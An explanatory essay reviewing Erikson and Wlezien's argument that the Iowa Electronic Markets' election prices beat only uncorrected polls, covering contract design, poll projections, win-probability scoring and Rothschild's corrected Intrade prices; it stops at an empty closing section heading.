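# Erikson and Wlezien's critique of the claim that the Iowa Electronic Markets beat polls

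## The Iowa Electronic Markets and the claim that they beat polls

The Iowa Electronic Markets are a small online futures exchange where people bet real money on elections. Faculty at the University of Iowa's business school have run the exchange since 1988 for teaching and research, and outsiders read its prices as forecasts. By the mid-2000s, many economists, lawyers and journalists believed that these prices predicted American presidential elections better than polls did. The political scientists Erikson and Wlezien (2008) disagreed in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?* They argued that the usual test compared prices, which forecast the Election Day result, with polls, which measured opinion weeks or months earlier. They also argued that polls did as well as the prices or better once they were converted into forecasts too.

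The claim mattered beyond elections because advocates of prediction markets (markets set up to forecast something) also wanted to use them for company sales, public policy and even terrorism. The Iowa record against the polls was probably their best evidence.

### The exchange and its two contracts

In March 1988 Jesse Jackson won 55 percent of the vote in Michigan's Democratic caucuses, a result the polls had not predicted. According to Scientific American's *When Markets Beat the Polls* (2008), three Iowa economists, George Neumann, Robert Forsythe and Forrest Nelson, complained about this over beer and wondered whether a market would have done better. The dean of the business college loved the idea, but the dean of arts and sciences, a political scientist, told them the market would be at best "a shadow of the polls".

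Trading opened to students and staff on June 1, 1988, and to anyone in the world in 1992. In "no-action" letters to the university, the federal futures regulator has promised to leave the exchange alone as long as it limits risk and conflicts of interest. Each trader may put in between $5 and $500, a range that the exchange kept in the prospectus for its current congressional market, Iowa Electronic Markets' *2026 U.S. House Control Winner-Takes-All Market* (2025). The sums are small by the standards of finance, and in 2004 the presidential vote-share market had 777 active traders and a turnover of $46,237.

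The Iowa Electronic Markets run two kinds of election market. In a vote-share market, a contract pays in proportion to the candidate's share of the vote. If a trader buys a contract for 40 cents and the candidate gets 44 percent, the exchange pays 44 cents and the trader makes 4 cents. In a winner-take-all market, a contract pays $1 if the candidate wins the popular vote, regardless of the Electoral College result, and nothing otherwise. A trader who paid 40 cents for this contract would lose all of it if the candidate got 44 percent in a two-way race, but would make 60 cents if the candidate won by a single vote.

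Traders can also sell before the election, and they can buy a "bundle" of one contract on each candidate from the exchange for $1 at any time. The bundle always pays back exactly $1, because vote shares sum to 100 percent and somebody has to win. Cash in an account earns no interest and trading is free. Gruca and Rietz (2024), in *Iowa Electronic Markets*, derive the standard reading of the prices from these rules. Traders as a group bear no risk and lose nothing by waiting, so a contract should sell for what people expect it to pay:

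- vote-share price = expected value of (the candidate's votes ÷ votes for all listed candidates), given what traders know that day
- winner-take-all price = q × $1 + (1 − q) × $0 = q dollars, where q is the probability that the candidate wins

The two numbers can look very different on the same day. On September 29, 2024, the Democratic contract stood at 54.5 cents in the vote-share market and 85.7 cents in the winner-take-all market: traders expected a clear lead and thought it fairly safe. (The Republican, Donald Trump, went on to win the popular vote.)

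The second formula is less reliable than the first. Charles Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University, built a model of the winner-take-all market in which, at a price of 50 cents, traders' average estimate of a candidate's chance of winning could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. In later models that allowed for traders' dislike of risk, the price was close to the average estimate, though Manski doubted that these models captured how real traders behave.

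### What polls measure

Most campaign polls are trial-heat polls, which ask people how they would vote if the election were held today. Some respondents are undecided or prefer a minor candidate, so researchers usually convert the result to a two-party vote share, a candidate's percentage of the votes for the two major parties alone. If a poll finds 48 percent for the Democrat, 42 for the Republican and 10 undecided, the Democrat's two-party share is 48 ÷ 90, or 53.3 percent. The conversion in effect splits the undecided in the same proportion as everybody else. Here, a "raw poll" is one that researchers have converted this way but not corrected for how polls have related to results in the past.

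If the Democrat then gets 51 percent of the two-party vote, the poll missed by 2.3 points. The average of such misses, ignoring their direction, is the mean absolute error. An error of 2.3 points in the share means an error of 4.6 points in the lead, because the other candidate's share is off by the same amount in the opposite direction. Newspapers usually report leads, and errors measured that way would be twice as large as those below.

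### Why prices might do better

Statisticians would reject the traders as a sample, since 75 percent of those in the 2000 vote-share market were men and 20 percent lived in Iowa. Believers in the market answer that traders don't need to be representative. A pollster needs a representative group because each respondent reports only his or her own vote. A trader makes money by forecasting how everyone else will vote, and a rich young man in Iowa may be good at that. *Iowa Electronic Markets provide foresight on elections, valuable education to students* (Murphy, 2024) quotes Thomas Gruca, the exchange's director, as saying that "you don't make money by trading with your heart".

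Betting also gives more weight to people who are confident, because they can bet more, and less to people who are often wrong, because they lose their stake or leave. Traders can also read the polls, the economic figures and the president's approval ratings, and decide how much of each to believe. The favourite example is the convention bounce. A candidate usually jumps in the polls during the party's national convention and then falls back. A trader who has seen this before has no reason to pay more for that candidate's contracts that week.

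Many traders do let their political preferences influence their trades. *Information Markets* (Hahn and Tetlock 2006) includes a survey of the 2004 traders by Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz, two of the exchange's own researchers. In it, 68 percent of self-described Democrats expected John Kerry to win, compared with 5 percent of Republicans. The Iowa team explains that prices are sensible despite this because of a minority of "marginal traders", who post offers and act quickly when a price looks wrong. In 1988 these traders had invested $56 on average, twice as much as the rest, and earned 9.6 percent, while the others typically earned nothing. James Surowiecki, whose book *The Wisdom of Crowds* did a lot to make these markets famous, thinks the marginal trader is a myth, since no small group has enough money to set the price.

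### How the claim spread

Surowiecki argued in his 2004 book that Iowa traders predict how people will vote more accurately than voters do when polled. The economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) wrote in *Prediction Markets* that the exchange had "outperformed large-scale polling organizations". They put the average error of its prices in the last week of four campaigns at about 1.5 points, against 2.1 for the final Gallup poll. They also cautioned that beating a mechanical reading of the polls was not very compelling and that independent analysts might be a better comparison, but later writers tended to omit this.

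The law professor Sunstein (2005), in *Group Judgments*, credited the Iowa Electronic Markets with "extraordinarily accurate judgments" and reported that they had outperformed polls 451 times out of 596. Hahn and Tetlock put the figure at more than 75 percent. By March 2008 the claim had appeared in a Scientific American headline.

The case that the market beats polls rests on one body of data, although several sources make it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz summarised a paper by the Iowa team. Sunstein took the Gallup comparison from Wolfers and Zitzewitz, and the figure of 451 out of 596 from an earlier paper by Hahn and Tetlock. The numbers 451 and 596 exactly match the Iowa team's later tallies for the four elections from 1988 to 2000. The case is best judged from the paper in which the Iowa researchers set it out in full.

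### The 964 polls

*Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) examined how accurate the Iowa market's prices were months before an election, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at election eve. For the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, Berg and colleagues collected every national poll they could find that was taken while the vote-share market was open. They preferred polls of likely voters, which tend to be more accurate. Tracking polls replace only part of their sample each day, so the researchers kept only tracking reports with no respondents in common.

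They then paired each of the 964 polls with the vote-share price at midnight on the poll's last day in the field, when traders could not have seen its results. They converted both numbers to two-party shares and checked which was closer to the actual vote, counting ties as wins for the poll.

The price was closer in 709 cases, or 74 percent. The size of the advantage depended on the date:

| Polls included | Mean absolute error, polls (points) | Mean absolute error, prices (points) |
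|---|---|---|
| All 964 | 3.37 | 1.82 |
| More than 100 days before the election | 4.49 | 2.65 |
| Last five days | 1.62 | 1.11 |

The prices had roughly half the error of the polls over the whole campaign, but by the final days they were ahead by only half a point. They did best between 66 and 100 days before the election, when they were closer to the result than the poll 84 percent of the time. Seven of the ten party conventions fell in that window, and the paper's graphs show that polls jump during conventions while prices barely move. This is decent evidence that traders discount the convention bounce.

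One objection is that the test compares the market with individual polls, even though traders can look at many polls at once. Berg and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a moving average of the latest five polls.

| Election | Polls | Price closer than the single poll | Price closer than the five-poll average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 59 | 58% | 52% |
| 1992 | 151 | 72% | 73% |
| 1996 | 157 | 87% | 94% |
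| 2000 | 229 | 76% | 76% |
| 2004 | 368 | 70% | 61% |
| All | 964 | 74% | 71% |

Averaging five independent polls cuts random sampling error by more than half. If sampling error had been the polls' main problem, averaging should have considerably reduced the market's lead over them. Overall the lead hardly shrank, and in 1996 it grew. Most polls in that campaign were wrong in the same direction. In the last month of the 2004 race, however, the five-poll average was closer to the result than the market price was more often than not.

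The yearly figures also show that the 964 polls provide less evidence than their number suggests. Berg and colleagues tested their results with the binomial distribution, which treats each poll as a separate coin toss, and most of the resulting p-values are zero to three decimal places. But polls from one campaign are not independent, because they are all compared with the same final result. Berg and colleagues also report that the price often stayed above or below every poll for long stretches. If the price is right during such a stretch, each new poll counts as another win for the market but adds little information. Dropping the overlapping tracking polls does not correct for this.

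The market came out ahead of the polls in all five elections, which would happen one time in 32 if prices and polls were evenly matched. In 1988 it beat 34 polls and lost to 25, a margin well within the range of luck. This is respectable evidence, but it falls far short of the near-certainty that the p-values suggest. The 2004 election alone supplies 38 percent of the polls.

Erikson and Wlezien reran the vote-share comparison on their own poll data and also found the price closer about three-quarters of the time, but they objected to comparing prices with raw polls. Berg and colleagues had used raw polls on purpose, partly because they wanted results that would apply in fields without a long history of polling. American presidential elections do have that history. Anyone who has followed a few campaigns knows that a convention bounce fades, and can discount a candidate's August numbers when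 forecasting the November result. Traders could make this correction, but the comparison used polls without it. The 74 percent therefore combines the effect of whatever traders know that polls don't contain with the effect of a correction that anybody with a record of old polls could have made without a market. We can't tell from that figure how much of the market's advantage would remain if the polls were corrected too.

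## Comparing vote-share prices with forecasts made from polls

Erikson and Wlezien never disputed the Iowa team's numbers. In the 2008 article they called the finding that prices beat raw polls "accurate and not in dispute", and Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, granted again that it holds in a "narrow sense". They objected to what people concluded from it. Their argument has four steps:

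1. A vote-share price is a forecast of the Election Day result, because that result decides what the contract pays.
2. A trial-heat poll records how people would vote on the day of the interview.
3. The gap between the two follows a pattern. Leads in the polls tend to shrink before Election Day, and the party that holds the White House tends to do better than its early polls.
4. Anyone with a record of old polls can use this pattern to turn a new poll into a forecast, and a fair test compares the price with that forecast.

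Nobody contests the first step. The second probably holds whether pollsters ask about the real election or an imaginary one held today. Berg and colleagues mention that before 1940 pollsters asked people how they would vote in the election itself. Later research found that the change of wording affected how many people said they were undecided but not the split between Democrats and Republicans. So someone asked in May how they will vote in November probably still reports a May preference.

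Only the third step needs evidence. Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, cites an estimate by the political scientist James Campbell, who plotted early-September polls against the results of the elections from 1952 to 1996. The slope of the fitted line was 0.55, so each extra point in a September poll corresponded to only about half a point more in November. The line also predicted 50 percent of the vote for a candidate of the incumbent party who polled 47 percent in early September.

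There are two usual explanations for shrinking leads. One is that polls contain noise, both from sampling and from short-lived reactions to events such as conventions. An unusually good poll for a candidate is likely to be partly noise, so the next one will probably be less good. The other is that campaigns tend to push voters towards the result one would have expected months earlier from "fundamentals" such as the economy and the president's popularity.

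### Turning a poll into a forecast

Erikson and Wlezien had a dataset of nearly all national trial-heat polls on presidential elections since 1952. For each of the last 200 days of each campaign they took the incumbent party's two-party share in the latest poll. They pooled polls that ended on the same day and carried the last poll forward when there was no new one. Then they fitted a straight line relating these polls to the results:

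projected vote = 50 + α + β × (poll − 50)

Both the vote and the poll are measured as the incumbent party's percentage of the two-party total. β is the fraction of a lead that remains on Election Day, and α is a fixed bonus or penalty for the incumbent party. If α were 0 and β were 1, the poll projection would equal the raw poll.

They fitted a separate line for each of the 200 days, using only elections before the one being projected. The projections for 1988 use the nine elections from 1952 to 1984, and those for 2004 use the thirteen from 1952 to 2000. For 2004, β starts below 0.4 and rises to about 0.8 by the end of the campaign. α is generally positive, especially in the summer, because early polls understate the incumbent party's eventual vote. Late in the campaign it is slightly negative, but the difference from zero is not statistically significant.

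Suppose the incumbent party's candidate leads 60 to 40 in May. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen here for illustration, the candidate's projected vote is 50 + 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 55 percent, so the 20-point lead shrinks to 10 points. If the challenger has the same lead in May, the incumbent party's projected vote is 50 + 1 − 0.4 × 10 = 47 percent, and the challenger's lead shrinks to 6 points. If the incumbent party's candidate leads 60 to 40 just before the election, with α = 0 and β = 0.8, the projection is 50 + 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 58 percent.

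Erikson and Wlezien used a 60–40 poll lead in May to explain what was wrong with the usual comparison. If the vote-share price that day is 55 cents and the incumbent goes on to win 55 percent, comparing the price with the raw poll gives the market an error of zero and the poll an error of five points. But with the illustrative values above, the poll also implies a forecast of 55 percent.

Erikson and Wlezien also compared each day's closing price with polls whose interviews had ended at least two days earlier. This allowed for the delay in publishing polls, so traders could have seen the results. The method favors the polls less than the Iowa team's, which matched each poll with the price on its last day of interviewing.

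### The results

The table below gives the errors in percentage points. The last column is the share of days on which the price was closer to the result than the poll projection was.

| Election | Mean absolute error, raw poll | Mean absolute error, price | Mean absolute error, poll projection | Price closer than projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 5.55 | 3.93 | 2.86 | 28% |
| 1992 | 7.06 | 5.68 | 4.21 | 25% |
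| 1996 | 5.32 | 1.01 | 1.76 | 64% |
| 2000 | 3.08 | 0.84 | 1.16 | 62% |
| 2004 | 1.52 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 41% |
| All days | 4.46 | 2.41 | 2.13 | 45% |

Against raw polls the market won easily, with about half the error, and the price was closer on 75 percent of days. Berg and colleagues got the same 75 percent when they counted days instead of polls. (The errors here are larger than in their main comparison because a count of days gives more weight to the early months, when polls are few and far from the result, and less weight to the heavily polled and fairly accurate campaign of 2004. Erikson and Wlezien also print the market's overall error as .47 of the polls' error, but the two figures in the same row of their table give .54. The slip doesn't affect the argument.)

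The correction cut the polls' error by more than half, from 4.46 points to 2.13. The market price was now slightly less accurate than the corrected polls on average, and closer to the actual vote on only 45 percent of days. This is a striking result for a crude method that uses only the latest poll, the date and which party is in office, with no information about the economy or the president's approval rating.

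When a forecast uses only the latest poll, a single odd poll moves the whole forecast. When Rothschild applied the method to individual states in 2008, the implied chance of winning jumped by an implausible 30 to 40 points from day to day in some races. To reduce this volatility, Erikson and Wlezien averaged their projections over seven days. The mean error of the projections fell to about 1.7 points, compared with 2.4 for the price, and the price was closer on only 37 percent of days. Averaging the prices as well made almost no difference.

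Averaging the raw polls helped little because they tend to be wrong in the same direction. The market still beat a weekly average of them on 73 percent of days. Averaging helps more after the correction, which removes most of this shared error, because much of the remaining error is noise from one poll to the next.

The correction also changes when markets appear to do well. Berg and colleagues found that prices beat raw polls by a statistically significant margin in every election when the vote was more than 100 days away, and they took this as a sign of how well traders see ahead. But compared with projections from the latest poll, the price was closer to the result on only 17 to 32 percent of days more than 120 days before the election. It was closer on 64 percent of days in the last month, and did equally well between 91 and 120 days out. If traders could foresee changes in opinion, their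 advantage ought to be greatest early on, when the most change is still to come. Most of the long-range advantage that Berg and colleagues measured seems to have come from leads shrinking, which the projections also capture.

This test could in turn be called unfair to the market, since it corrects the polls but not the prices. Erikson and Wlezien answered that a price is already a forecast, but they also tried correcting the prices. There were no Iowa prices from before 1988, so for each election they fitted a line relating prices to results in the other four and used it to adjust the prices. The poll projections were then closer to the result on 64 percent of dates and in four of the five elections. When they also limited the poll correction to data from the other four elections, the polls were still closer on 62 percent of dates and in four of the five elections.

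These checks are useful but weak. A line fitted to four points is very unreliable, and adjusting prices with it could easily make them less accurate. The second check at least handicaps the polls in the same way, so it is hard to argue that they did better only because they had a longer history.

### What a trader could have earned

Erikson and Wlezien also imagined a computer program that bought one vote-share contract every day, always on the candidate the polls rated higher than the market did. They estimated its profit at about 1.4 percent, because the weekly projections were on average 0.7 points more accurate than the prices, and a contract costs about 50 cents, so 50 cents would become 50.7.

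This is only a rough estimate. It treats the difference between two forecast errors as the trader's profit, but the actual profit can be very different. If the price is 50, the projection 52 and the result 55, the errors differ by two points but the trader makes five cents. The estimate also assumes that the program's own purchases wouldn't move the price, which is doubtful in a market with so few traders.

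If a straight line fitted to old polls beats the price, traders could have bet on its forecasts until the price was right. The small profit helps explain why they didn't. A return of 1.4 percent on the maximum stake of $500 is $7, and few people would assemble decades of polls for that. The limit on stakes also means that a trader who did have a better forecast could not bet much on it.

### What five elections can show

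The poll projections were more accurate than the market overall only because of the 1988 and 1992 elections. In the three elections from 1996 to 2004, the market did modestly better. Its mean error was about 0.91 points, compared with about 1.24 for projections from the latest poll, and its price was closer to the result on 56 percent of days.

The 1988 and 1992 elections can reasonably be treated differently from later ones. The 1988 market had 155 active traders, all from the University of Iowa. It correctly discounted the summer surge of the Democrat, Michael Dukakis, who led George H. W. Bush by 17 points in one poll, but the projections from polls were more accurate over the campaign as a whole. In 1992 traders overestimated Bush until the last days before he lost to Bill Clinton. Erikson and Wlezien suggest that some traders may have been relying on the economist Ray Fair's model, which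 had an excellent record and forecast that Bush would win 56 percent of the two-party vote. If so, one mistaken belief that lasted for months appears in the data as many separate cases in which the market was less accurate than the projections. Erikson and Wlezien also accept that the Iowa market may have improved with time.

However, the market's lead after 1996 depends on using only the latest poll. The seven-day average of projections had a smaller error than the price in four of the five elections, including 1996 and 2004. In 2000 its error was larger by a fraction of a point. A sensible forecaster would surely look at more than one poll, so the weekly average is the better test of how well polls can forecast, though Erikson and Wlezien chose it, like the rest of their method, after all five results were known. They fitted the lines only to earlier elections, which is an important safeguard,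 but nobody had published these projections during the campaigns.

The bigger problem is that the comparison covers only five elections. Erikson and Wlezien report a t-statistic of over 11 for the advantage of the weekly projections and a probability below 1 in 10,000 that their trading program would lose money. They acknowledge in a footnote that the daily observations are not independent and that their inferences rest on five elections. This caveat matters much more than the t-statistic, which overstates the evidence in the same way as the Iowa team's p-values.

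In a rough calculation from the yearly table that counts each election once, the projections from the latest poll were more accurate than the price by an average of 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.42, so the advantage could easily be luck. The weekly projections were more accurate than the price in four of the five elections, but if the two methods were evenly matched, the polls would do at least that well about 19 percent of the time. The market was more accurate than raw polls in all five elections, which is stronger evidence by the same standard.

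There is little reason to be confident that poll projections are more accurate than vote-share prices. The case against the market's superiority is much stronger, because it requires only that the projections be as accurate as the prices. People had claimed that prices were far more accurate than polls, but a simple correction to the polls, based on public information, removed that gap.

### The defence of raw polls

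Berg and colleagues cited Erikson and Wlezien among others who had proposed such corrections, and gave three reasons for leaving the corrections out. The first was that other fields lack a polling history. That matters to a company deciding whether to set up a market to forecast sales of a new product, but it doesn't support the claim about presidential elections. It also makes the Iowa record less useful as evidence for those other fields, because traders in Iowa had a polling history to learn from that traders forecasting a new product's sales would lack.

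Their second reason was that researchers don't agree on which correction is best. This has some merit, because a critic free to choose any correction could probably find one that beats the market. Merely switching from the latest poll to a weekly average turns the 1996 election from a win for the market into a win for the polls. But forecasters who disagree about the exact formula still agree that early leads should shrink. Using the raw poll amounts to choosing β = 1, which the record clearly rules out for early polls.

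The third reason was that newspapers print raw polls and the public takes them as a sign of who will win. After the polls wrongly predicted Harry Truman's defeat in 1948, a commission under the statistician Frederick Mosteller recommended that pollsters report their raw results, and Berg and colleagues say that the industry has followed this advice "religiously". The Iowa price was a better guide in all five elections for a reader who would otherwise take the latest headline number as a forecast. In late September 2024, however, the vote-share price was further from the eventual result than a polling average was. The price gave the Democrats 54.5 percent, while a New York Times average shown by Gruca and Rietz had them ahead 49 to 46, a two-party share of 51.6 percent. That was a single price from a thinly traded market, but in the same article Gruca and Rietz still cited the 74 percent figure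 as evidence of the market's accuracy.

Justin Wolfers, the economist whose survey with Eric Zitzewitz had helped spread the claim, made a similar defence in January 2008, in a public exchange with Erikson and the statistician Andrew Gelman. Wolfers had written in the Wall Street Journal that the markets were superior to polls, and Gelman had cited the new paper in reply. Wolfers gave the example of Howard Dean's presidential campaign, which prices had shown collapsing before the 2004 Iowa caucuses. The political science site Good Authority noted that polls had shown this too, with John Kerry leading in six of the seven taken in the week before the vote.

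In the exchange, Wolfers conceded that corrected polls and market prices were about equally accurate, and thought there had been too few elections to tell which was better. But he drew a more optimistic conclusion from this than Erikson did. If prices match carefully corrected polls, he argued, traders must be doing something like the correction themselves, and a person without the time or skill to do it can simply look up the price. He also objected to the defence that polls are only snapshots, complaining that pollsters are happy to sell their numbers as forecasts until the forecasts turn out badly.

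Gelman was open to the idea that markets might be better than polls, as long as people said what they meant by "the polls". Parties typically gain 5 to 10 points in the polls after their conventions, and no sensible forecaster would take those numbers at face value. He thought people were confusing the claim that raw polls make poor forecasts with the claim that markets do about as well as corrected polls or better. Most of the evidence that markets beat polls was evidence for the first claim. His blog post *Battle of the election forecasters* was less careful, introducing the paper as an explanation of why markets "have been inferior to the polls" without mentioning in that sentence that the polls needed correcting first.

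Wolfers replied that a fixed rule for discounting convention bounces will go wrong in years when a convention really changes people's minds. This is a fair criticism of any mechanical correction, and traders can in principle make exceptions. But the 1992 campaign doesn't suggest that they were good at it. Clinton's lead lasted, and Erikson and Wlezien describe traders as waiting for a Republican trend that never came.

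Wolfers seems to be right that the market is useful in practice, since anyone can look up the price for free and it is about as accurate as a projection built from decades of polls. But this is a much smaller claim than the one that made the Iowa market famous. It also depends on there being no convenient alternative, and one soon appeared. In March 2008 Nate Silver launched FiveThirtyEight, a website that averaged the polls, corrected them and published the resulting forecasts.

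Wolfers and Erikson had a friendly bet on whether markets would beat even corrected polls in a larger sample, with Wolfers backing the markets and Erikson the polls. They planned to settle it with around 100 markets on state-by-state races from 2004 and 2008. Rothschild, a doctoral student of Wolfers, ran a similar test on 74 presidential and Senate races from 2008, using markets that paid only on who won.

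## Comparing win probabilities, and the overpricing of unlikely winners

Most people who look up an election market want to know who will win, and Iowa's winner-take-all market addresses that directly. It also had more trading than the vote-share market. To compare its prices with polls, Erikson and Wlezien had to turn each poll projection into a probability of winning. They assumed that the result would follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on the projected vote:

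win probability = Φ((projected vote − 50) ÷ forecast error)

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The forecast error is the standard deviation, in points, and depends mainly on how far past results fell from the fitted line for that day of the campaign. It also grows when the current poll is far from the average of past polls.

Suppose a candidate's projected vote is 53 percent. If the forecast error is 4 points, the projection is 0.75 standard deviations above 50 percent, and the candidate has a 77 percent chance of winning. If the error is 2 points, the projection is 1.5 standard deviations above 50 percent, and the chance is 93 percent. The same projected lead means a higher chance of winning late in the campaign because polls predict the result better then.

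The bell curve makes these probabilities slightly too extreme because it treats the size of the forecast error as known, when for 1992 it was estimated from only ten elections. The usual correction for a small sample, a t-distribution (here with eight degrees of freedom), would lower the 93 percent to about 91.

### The results from 1992 to 2004

Iowa had no winner-take-all market in 1988, so the test covers four elections and 656 days. Each day's error is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Al Gore counts as the winner in 2000 because the contract paid on the popular vote.

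| Election | Days | Mean absolute error, price | Mean absolute error, polls | Price closer than polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 116 | .38 | .22 | 15% |
| 1996 | 198 | .29 | .08 | 1% |
| 2000 | 188 | .50 | .43 | 30% |
| 2004 | 154 | .45 | .31 | 9% |
| All days | 656 | .41 | .26 | 13% |

On average the prices gave the eventual winner a 59 percent chance, and the polls gave 74 percent. The polls were closer to the outcome on 87 percent of days, a far more lopsided result than in the vote-share market. (A note under the table in the article explains the .38 for 1992 by an average price of .62 for George H. W. Bush in 1988. But that market didn't exist in 1988, and Bush lost in 1992, so .38 is simply his average price that year.)

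The polls did best in 1996, when they implied a near-certain win for Bill Clinton long before prices did. Their advantage over prices was weakest in 2000, when neither made Gore the favorite late in the campaign. The polls beat the prices that year only because they had implied a higher chance of a Gore win earlier.

Erikson and Wlezien also reported a 15 percent profit for their imaginary trading program. They again seem to have treated the difference between the average errors (.41 and .26) as the profit. The actual profit was probably larger. The program would have picked the winner on 87 percent of days, and a rough calculation from the yearly figures gives a gain of about 28 cents on contracts costing about 59 cents. But this is the profit from betting on the same four elections over and over, so it is weak evidence of what the strategy would earn in a fifth.

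The timing of the errors is more informative than the profit. More than 90 days before the election, prices stayed near 50 cents whether the polls implied a toss-up or an almost certain winner. Prices followed the polls a little more closely over the next two months and nearly matched the probabilities the polls implied in the last 30 days.

### Why prices stayed near 50 cents

Traders might have expected a closer vote than the polls implied, or been less certain about their forecast. Erikson and Wlezien distinguished these possibilities by comparing same-day prices in the two Iowa markets, one on vote share and the other on who would win. For the same expected lead, the leader's chance of winning was lower in the markets than in the poll projections. They concluded that traders expected more surprises during campaigns than actually happen, and so overestimated the trailing candidate's chances.

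The formula above can also be solved for the uncertainty that a pair of prices implies. Taken at face value, the Democratic prices of September 29, 2024 (54.5 and 85.7 cents) imply that traders expected a forecast error of about 4.2 points. Erikson and Wlezien found that such pairs of prices implied larger errors than those in the polling record.

But a price near 50 cents could come from the favorite-longshot bias rather than a mistaken belief about campaigns. Erikson and Wlezien raised this bias in a footnote. It makes betting prices too high for unlikely winners and too low for likely ones, and gamblers have long shown it at racetracks. In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) tested whether racetrack bettors enjoy risk or misjudge probabilities. They checked which theory could also explain the prices of more complicated bets, such as naming the first two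 horses. The evidence favored misjudged probabilities.

Rothschild offered a different explanation, which allows for traders judging the odds accurately. A trader who gives a candidate a 95 percent chance 60 days before the election might bid only about 85 cents, because the bet ties up money and trading costs 1.5 cents per dollar. These costs can't fully explain the low bid, since someone who pays 86.5 cents, including the fee, for an expected 95 earns about 10 percent in two months, which is a lot to demand for waiting. The cost explanation is weaker for Iowa, which charged no trading fees. Rothschild added that traders may also prefer longshots.

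What the test shows depends on why traders overprice unlikely winners. They are poor forecasters if they really believe that a strong favourite has a 60 percent chance. But if they believe the chance is 95 percent and bid 85 cents, their forecast is good and a reader can recover it by correcting the price.

### How to score a probability

The test measured errors by absolute distance, which rewards overconfidence. Suppose a candidate's true chance is 60 percent. A forecaster who honestly says 60 percent will be off by .40 if the candidate wins and by .60 if the candidate loses:

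expected absolute error = .6 × .40 + .4 × .60 = .48

A forecaster who says 100 percent will be off by nothing 60 percent of the time and by 1 the rest of the time, for an expected error of .40. The exaggerated forecast gets the better score. Squared error fixes this:

- saying 60 percent: .6 × .40² + .4 × .60² = .24
- saying 100 percent: .6 × 0² + .4 × 1² = .40

Expected squared error is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. But if a candidate's true chance of winning is above 50 percent, expected absolute error keeps falling as the forecast moves towards 100 percent.

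The polls' probabilities were more extreme than the market prices, so measuring absolute error favored the polls. Squared error would probably not have reversed the overall result. Whichever forecast is closer to the outcome on a given day has the smaller error on both measures, so the polls would still have been closer on 87 percent of days. But squared error would have penalized the wide daily swings in the polls' probabilities, and might have made the market more accurate than the polls in 2000.

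Changing the scoring rule also doesn't solve the problem of having only four elections. On most days in each election, the polls implied a higher chance of victory for the eventual winner than market prices did. When that happens, the bolder forecast scores better under any sensible rule, even if its probabilities were too extreme and the favourites were lucky.

A rough calculation that counts each election once gives much weaker evidence for the polls than "87 percent of 656 days" suggests. The polls' average probabilities imply that the chance of all four winners winning was .78 × .92 × .57 × .69, or about 28 percent. The average prices imply that it was .62 × .71 × .50 × .55, or about 12 percent. The results were therefore a little over twice as likely if the polls' probabilities were right as if the prices were.

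### Rothschild's corrected prices

Erikson and Wlezien corrected the polls for their known biases but compared them with uncorrected winner-take-all prices. Rothschild objected that the favourite-longshot bias is just as systematic as the fading of poll leads, and just as easy to correct. He tested this on 74 races from 2008, 50 state presidential contests and 24 Senate contests, over the last 130 days of the campaign. He used prices from Intrade, a commercial exchange with no limit on stakes, because none of its competitors covered all the races.

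He corrected the prices with a formula that Andrew Leigh, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz had fitted to presidential betting markets from 1880 to 2004:

debiased price = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and multiplying by 1.64 moves that number further from zero. For a price of 0.85, Φ⁻¹ is 1.04, which becomes 1.70 when multiplied, and Φ converts that back to a debiased price of about 0.955. A price of 0.60 becomes 0.66, and a price of 0.10 becomes 0.02. A price of 0.50 doesn't change, so the formula never changes which candidate is ahead.

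For his poll-based forecasts, Rothschild first tried the method based on the latest poll, but dropped it because its state forecasts swung so widely from day to day. He instead fitted a straight line through all of a race's polls to date and corrected its level using earlier elections. This was a reasonable improvement, but he didn't test Erikson and Wlezien's own remedy for noisy polls, the seven-day average. He also included FiveThirtyEight's published probabilities. Nobody could have tuned these after the election, but he had only 14 sets of its presidential forecasts, mostly from late in the campaign.

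On the eve of the election, the forecasts all favored the winner in every Senate race and in 49 or 50 of the 51 presidential contests, including Washington, D.C. Counting correct calls could not distinguish them, so Rothschild compared their squared errors.

FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecasts were slightly more accurate on average than raw Intrade prices. In the presidential races, raw prices were as accurate as the forecasts or slightly more so in the first half of the period, but less accurate in the second half because they understated the favorites' chances in safe states. Rothschild noted that this agreed with the earlier Iowa result.

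In the presidential races, debiased prices had a smaller squared error than both poll-based forecasts, and the difference was statistically significant until mid-September. The advantage came mostly from early forecasts and uncertain races. In the Senate races, the differences were small and not significant.

The market's worst period came after the Republican convention in September, although traders are supposed to be good at discounting convention bounces. Intrade's price for the national popular vote put John McCain above 50 percent, while the forecast from the trend in the polls kept him below. He lost by 7.4 points. FiveThirtyEight also overreacted in the state races, and for a time the simple trend forecast beat both FiveThirtyEight and debiased Intrade prices.

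Rothschild also asked whether each forecast contained information that the other lacked. He fitted this equation to the results:

probability of winning = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(debiased price) + c × Φ⁻¹(poll-based forecast))

If the weight on the price (b) or on the polls (c) is zero, that source adds nothing to the other. The table gives the estimated weights, with an asterisk where they differ from zero at the 5 percent level.

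| Forecasts included | Price with poll trend: price | Price with poll trend: polls | Price with FiveThirtyEight: price | Price with FiveThirtyEight: FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.25* | 0.45* | 0.98* | 0.85 |
| Before Labor Day | 1.41* | 0.27 | 1.17 | 0.51 |
| Uncertain races | 1.15* | 0.36 | 0.96* | 0.77 |

Prices clearly added something to the trend in the polls. Rothschild went further and concluded that a combined forecast would rely heavily on Intrade and might do just as well without either poll-based forecast. The figures for FiveThirtyEight don't support that. Its weight is 0.85 (standard error 0.46), close to the price's 0.98 (standard error 0.42). Only the price's weight passes the significance threshold, but both are near it, so the difference doesn't justify dropping FiveThirtyEight's forecast. Combining the two seems better than using the price alone.

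### How much the reply settles

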